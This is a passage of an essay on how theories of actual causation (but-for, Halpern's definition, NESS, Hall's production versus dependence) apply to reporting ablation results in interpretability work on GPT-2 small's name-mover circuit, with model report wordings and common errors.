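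These groups are the same as the smallest sufficient sets. For the seven heads they would be {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, provided we also count the fact that the negative contributions total only −0.8. Berker's account and the NESS test therefore pick out the same five heads, although they differ on whether the relation is causal.

They disagree with Chockler and Halpern about degrees. Berker argues that a second person who enters a room does not make the first person only half responsible for somebody being there. Dividing responsibility also gives inconsistent results, because we can describe the same grounds more or less finely. Xanthippe's widowhood might rest on four facts, one of which is that she was married to Socrates when he died. That fact rests on two others, that they had a wedding and that they never divorced. Socrates' death would then be both one-quarter and one-fifth responsible.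 Splitting head 1 into two components caused the same problem for the degrees of responsibility of heads 2 and 3. This is a good reason not to read a degree as a share of the credit, but we can still use it to count how many changes are needed before a head passes a but-for test, given a stated choice of components.

Berker's distinction fits the margin well. Once the heads have produced their outputs, the margin of 2.6 is just the sum of their seven contributions. Lewis required a cause to be distinct from its effect, but head 1's contribution of 1.2 is part of the margin. It is therefore more accurate to say that head 1 contributed 1.2 to the margin than that it caused the margin.

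The distinction fits the model's answer less well, because the model writes a token in a further step that takes the scores as input. A researcher can overwrite the scores after the last layer and make the model write "John" while every head's output stays the same. By contrast, nobody can make most people in a room left-handed without changing who is there or which hand they use. The heads' outputs and the written token are distinct events with a process between them, so we can ask whether the outputs caused the token. The same is true when a later head reads the residual stream, because its response is a new computation and not a term in the original sum.

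## Deciding what to report as a cause

In all four small models, removing any single component leaves the answer unchanged, so the but-for test cannot distinguish a head that wrote the answer from a backup that did nothing. The other definitions can, though they sometimes give different results. The table shows what each of them counts as a cause when the effect is the model's choice of the right token. "NESS" means the version that works through one structural equation at a time.

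| Model and candidate | But-for test | Halpern's 2015 definition | NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or: A | Not a cause | Part of a cause, with B | Cause |
| Triggered backup: primary head P | Not a cause | Cause, with B frozen at 0 | Cause |
| Triggered backup: readiness R | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Cancelling paths: c | Not a cause | Cause, with r frozen at −1.7 | Cause |
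| Cancelling paths: r | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Additive margin: a | Not a cause | Part of a cause, with b or with c | Cause |

The verdicts on c and r assume that r stays between −1.7 and 1.0. If the effect is the exact margin instead of the token, then c, r and a all pass the but-for test.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that would settle the differences between the columns. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts fully analyses causation, but that some distinguish useful concepts, such as total, contributing and actual cause. Fischer (2021) defends several concepts of actual causation, partly on the grounds that causal concepts have several functions. This suggests choosing a test to suit the report's purpose.

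### Producing an answer and being something it depends on

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argues that the word "cause" covers both dependence, which the but-for test detects, and production, in which one event helps to bring another about. The two usually occur together, but redundancy can allow production without dependence. For example, Suzy's throw produces the shattering of the bottle, although the shattering doesn't depend on her throw.

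The reverse also happens. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy is flying a bomber, and Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot her down. The bombing depends on Billy's action, but he is hundreds of miles away and nothing passes from him to Suzy or her target. Hall calls this double prevention because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

The name-mover circuit seems to contain both relations. Name movers produce "Mary" in a fairly literal sense. S-inhibition heads are more like Billy, because they only stop the name movers from copying "John".

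Hall warns that the distinction can shift with the level of description. He describes a neuron that fires only if it receives two signals, so both appear to produce the firing. Inside the neuron, however, one signal only blocks something that would have stopped the other. An S-inhibition head raises the same problem. At the level of heads, it sends a signal to a name mover, which then writes "Mary". At the level of attention weights, it lowers the weight on "John", and the other weights rise because all the weights must sum to one. A claim that one component produced an answer should therefore state the level of description.

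### Northcott's defence of the but-for test

*Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation* (Northcott, 2021) defends the view that causation is simply dependence, which most philosophers think preemption refutes. Northcott's main reason comes from scientific practice, where controlled experiments and most statistical methods in medicine and the social sciences are used to find whatever makes a difference to an outcome. If causation is dependence, we can predict what an intervention would do from knowing the causes.

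Northcott's other reason is that people judge preemption cases less consistently than the standard examples suggest. In one of his stories, a meteorite breaks a window just before a second one would have. In another, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new guest, who would otherwise have got one from a large stack. Northcott asked about 40 people per story whether the preempting event was a cause, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.24 for the first meteorite but 5.59 for the returned coupon.

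Northcott infers that we have to reject one of these judgements, and he rejects the one about the meteorite. He suggests that people normally count an event as a cause if it is of a kind that would bring about the effect, but stop doing so when a story makes the effect look inevitable, so the judgement about the meteorite resembles an optical illusion. He admits that the survey results fit the opposite diagnosis equally well, in which the judgement about the coupon is the illusion. He rejects that diagnosis because it would not fit any satisfactory wider theory. The survey is therefore mostly evidence that intuition is unreliable here, and his case has to depend mainly on the argument from scientific practice.

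Northcott's view implies that the name movers in GPT-2 small do not cause "Mary" on a typical prompt. This is useful to anyone considering removing them. But in the triggered-backup model, the smallest combination the answer depends on is the primary head together with the backup's readiness. A researcher who reported only dependence would give an idle backup the same status as the head that wrote the word.

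If Northcott is right about framing, the wording of a report could also change what readers conclude. A report on the same prompt could truthfully say either "the model still wrote 'Mary' without the head", which makes the answer sound inevitable, or "the head copied 'Mary' to the output", which makes the head sound like a cause.

### Matching the test to the purpose

Someone who asks why the model wrote "Mary" may want to know what led up to the answer, or why nothing stopped it. Hall illustrates the difference with an example in which Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy trips while running to stop her, and the window breaks. If we ask why the window broke even though Billy set out to prevent it, we should be told that he tripped, and it would be misleading to reply that Suzy threw a rock. In GPT-2 small, the name movers explain what led up to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads explain why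 the model wrote "Mary" even though "John" appeared twice, and the backups explain why it still wrote "Mary" after a researcher removed the name movers.

The but-for test leaves out too much to explain what led up to one output. Under both Halpern's definition and the NESS test, P is a cause and R is not. Halpern's definition is easier to confirm by experiment, but the NESS test is more informative when several heads act in parallel, because it covers what each head could do without the others.

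To predict what an edit will do, we should use the but-for test, because the rest of the network can respond to the edit. If we froze the rest of GPT-2 small, we would wrongly predict that removing the name movers gives the two names almost equal scores. The contrast value should also match the edit, so a zero ablation is a poor guide to an edit that makes a head produce its average output. If the edit will remove several heads, the experiment has to remove them together.

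In Hall's example of why decisions should follow dependence, you care only about your team winning. It will certainly win if you sit out and will probably lose if you play. Playing is the only way you could help to produce a victory, but you should sit out. Hall adds that production matters to a decision if we care how the outcome comes about. A bank might want its model to approve loans without using an applicant's age, even if the approvals would be the same either way. The bank would then need to know what produced each decision, which it could not learn from an ablation that left the decisions unchanged.

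Credit can be divided among components only by dividing a quantity into their contributions. Direct contributions to the margin work if the model's rescaling factor is held fixed, because they add up and show which components opposed the answer. The effects of removing components don't work when the components compensate for one another, as they do in the name-mover circuit, because the separate effects don't add up to the effect of removing the components together. The token itself can't be divided this way, and degrees of responsibility for it are not shares of credit.

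A description of how the network performs a whole task should include components that do little on most prompts. Backup and opposing components affect how the network responds to damage or unusual input, and a head that is idle on one prompt may write the answer on another. Such a description requires results from many prompts and several kinds of intervention.

### From one prompt to a general claim

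Suppose a researcher shows that head 9.9 was an actual cause of "Mary" on one prompt. On the next prompt, head 9.6 might supply most of the margin, or a backup might already be active. Freezing the same components might also fail to reveal that the answer depends on 9.9. One prompt is enough to prove that 9.9 can cause such an answer, but not that it usually does.

Repeating the test on more prompts would support a general claim. If 9.9 were a cause on 40 of 50 randomly chosen prompts, we could estimate that it is a cause on about 80% of prompts of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The estimate would not cover other kinds of prompt. For example, we can infer little about how the head behaves in a news article from sentences about two people and a drink. The researcher should also report whether they tried the same frozen sets on every prompt, since a longer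 search tends to find more causes.

Inferring what happened on one prompt from a general claim is equally risky. Hall discusses an example in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning then sets it on fire in June. The June fire depended on the rain, although the rain did not help to produce it. We could not work out this relationship just from the general truth that heavy rain puts out fires and does not start them. Similarly, head 10.7 usually lowers the score of the right name, but we still have to measure what it did on a particular prompt.

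### Are parallel heads causes individually or only together?

In the either-or model, Halpern's definition calls each head part of a cause, and the NESS test calls each a cause. Philosophers disagree on the same point about two thrown rocks that hit a window at once. Schaffer (2003) argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that each throw is a cause. On the collective view, the two throws together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself. Schaffer says that Lewis and Mackie found intuition too unclear to decide the matter and adopted the collective view for theoretical reasons.

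One argument for the collective view is Hugh Mellor's claim that a cause must raise the probability of its effect if it is to explain the effect or be a means to it. If one rock is already certain to break the window, the other doesn't raise the probability that it breaks. Schaffer replies that preemption shows this requirement is wrong. Suppose a determined vandal with a weak arm throws a rock, which stops a stronger but more timid vandal from throwing. The weak throw may lower the chance that the window breaks, but if it does break the window, it is clearly a cause.

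Schaffer also argues that each throw does what we expect of a cause. Knowing about only one rock, we could still predict that the window would break and explain why it did. Throwing that rock harder would have changed how the window broke. A judge would not excuse either vandal because the other also threw a rock. An unbroken process also leads from each throw to the window. Many theories of preemption distinguish the cause from the backup by whose process ran to completion, and here both did.

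His argument about collective powers applies particularly well to neural networks. If neither rock causes anything by itself, it is mysterious how the pair can break a window. If each rock contributes enough force to break the window, it is hard to see why it is not a cause. In a network, we can measure each head's contribution and check whether it would have been enough alone. The argument is weaker in the additive model, where no single head is enough and a defender of the collective view can say that only a group of heads reaches the threshold.

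Schaffer's last argument is about language. People tend to think of nine riflemen as nine causes of a death, but of one firing squad as a single cause. He explains this by noting that we often mention only the cause under discussion. He thinks the collective view has no comparable explanation of why nine riflemen seem to be nine causes. Similarly, people could count three causes when they read "three name movers" but one when they read "the name-moving mechanism".

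Schaffer points out that overdetermination does not require a coincidence. When a sledgehammer flattens a chestnut, either half of the hammerhead would have been enough, and the halves arrive together because they are joined. Training could similarly give two heads the same function for a common reason, making them equally good candidates for the cause. But dividing things into parts this way quickly multiplies causes on Schaffer's view. If a head adds 3.0 to the margin where 1.0 would be enough, we can divide its output into two halves that are each enough, and both halves are then causes. To avoid this, a report has to state its unit of analysis.

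Someone who agrees with Schaffer would write: "Heads A and B each caused the model to choose 'Mary'. Either would have been enough without the other." A defender of the collective view would write: "Heads A and B together caused the model to choose 'Mary'. Neither did so individually." Schaffer's arguments seem stronger than Mellor's when we can measure what each head contributes, but the first sentence of either report is misleading without the second. A reader who saw only "each caused" might expect the answer to change if one head were removed, and a reader who saw only "together caused" might think the model needed both.

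### Reporting results without the word "cause"

A researcher could avoid these disputes by reporting only what each intervention did. This has some appeal, because people who disagree about causation can still agree on the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions a similarly pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help us predict or control the network.

A list of results doesn't show which ones matter. In the triggered-backup model, removing P or R leaves the answer unchanged, and restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. These results make P and R look alike, although P wrote the answer and R only kept a backup ready. Removing each one with B frozen at 0 distinguishes them. But choosing that test already relies on a view about actual causation, because we freeze B at 0 to match its idle state on this prompt and find out what the process that actually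 ran contributed.

A report that avoids the word "cause" may still make causal claims, because "copied", "suppressed" and "compensated for" are all causal verbs. Using them without defining "cause" leaves the reader unsure what is being claimed. It seems better to give the results, then make a causal claim and state which definition of causation it relies on.

### Four model reports

These reports use the small models, with zero as the contrast value. The first is for a primary head:

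> By Halpern's 2015 definition, head P caused the model to choose "Mary" over "John" on this prompt. Setting P's output to zero alone left the choice unchanged, but doing so with head B frozen at its normal output changed the choice to "John".

The null result belongs in the report because it warns anyone who plans to remove P that the answer will survive. A report on the idle backup needs to separate what it did from what it can do:

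> Head B did not help produce the choice of "Mary" over "John" on this prompt, because its output was zero. When we set head P to zero with nothing frozen, B became active and the model still chose "Mary". When we also froze B at its normal output, the model chose "John".

This wording would be wrong for the known backups in GPT-2 small, which already support the answer in the intact model. For an opposing component, the margin is the more informative effect:

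> Component r lowered the margin of "Mary" over "John" on this prompt. Setting r to zero with nothing frozen raised the margin from 1.3 to 3.0, and the model chose "Mary" in both runs. When we set component c to zero with nothing frozen, r's contribution rose from −1.7 to 1.0.

The last sentence reports compensation without calling r a dormant backup, which would be false here because r was active throughout. A report on one of many voters should cover both the margin and the token:

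> Head a added 1.0 to a margin of 1.5 for "Mary" over "John". Setting a to zero, with the other two heads frozen at their normal outputs, lowered the margin to 0.5, and the model still chose "Mary". Setting a and one other head to zero, with the third frozen, made the model choose "John". Head a was part of a cause of the choice under Halpern's 2015 definition and a cause under the NESS test.

### Common errors

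The most common mistake is to conclude that a component was not a cause because ablating it changed nothing. In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman compares such cases to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, but both played a causal role. We can't go back in time and prevent each in turn, but Yetman points out that we can do the equivalent with a language model by rerunning it on the same input.

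Removing two components one at a time cannot show whether both produced the answer, one was an idle backup, or both were irrelevant, because the answer would survive each removal in all three cases. Until further experiments distinguish these cases, researchers should report only that removing either component alone did not change the answer.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a backup with the intact network's output. In GPT-2 small, the name movers contribute far more to that output than the known backups do. Measuring the backups after removing the name movers shows only what they contribute in the damaged network.

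A further mistake is to present one circuit as the only explanation of a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to detect whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They then ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and could interpret each as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

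Redundancy can allow several circuits to fit the same behaviour. In the triggered-backup model, a circuit containing only R and B gives the right answer whenever R is 1, because B, which was silent in the full model, switches on once P is missing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would call this circuit behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because its outputs match the model's but its intermediate activations do not. They argue that each model has a unique underlying explanation, but checking intermediate states may not be enough to find it. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms and parts of the same tiny network.

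Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, and think the best division depends on what we want to explain or control. This is a good reason to accept both an account in terms of heads and one in terms of neurons. It does not resolve the conflict Méloux and colleagues found, because they kept the purpose and the type of explanation fixed. A researcher who has found one circuit can report that it reproduces the behaviour on the tested prompts, and can describe how the experiment treated the rest of the network. To call it "the" circuit, the researcher would also have to rule out the alternatives.
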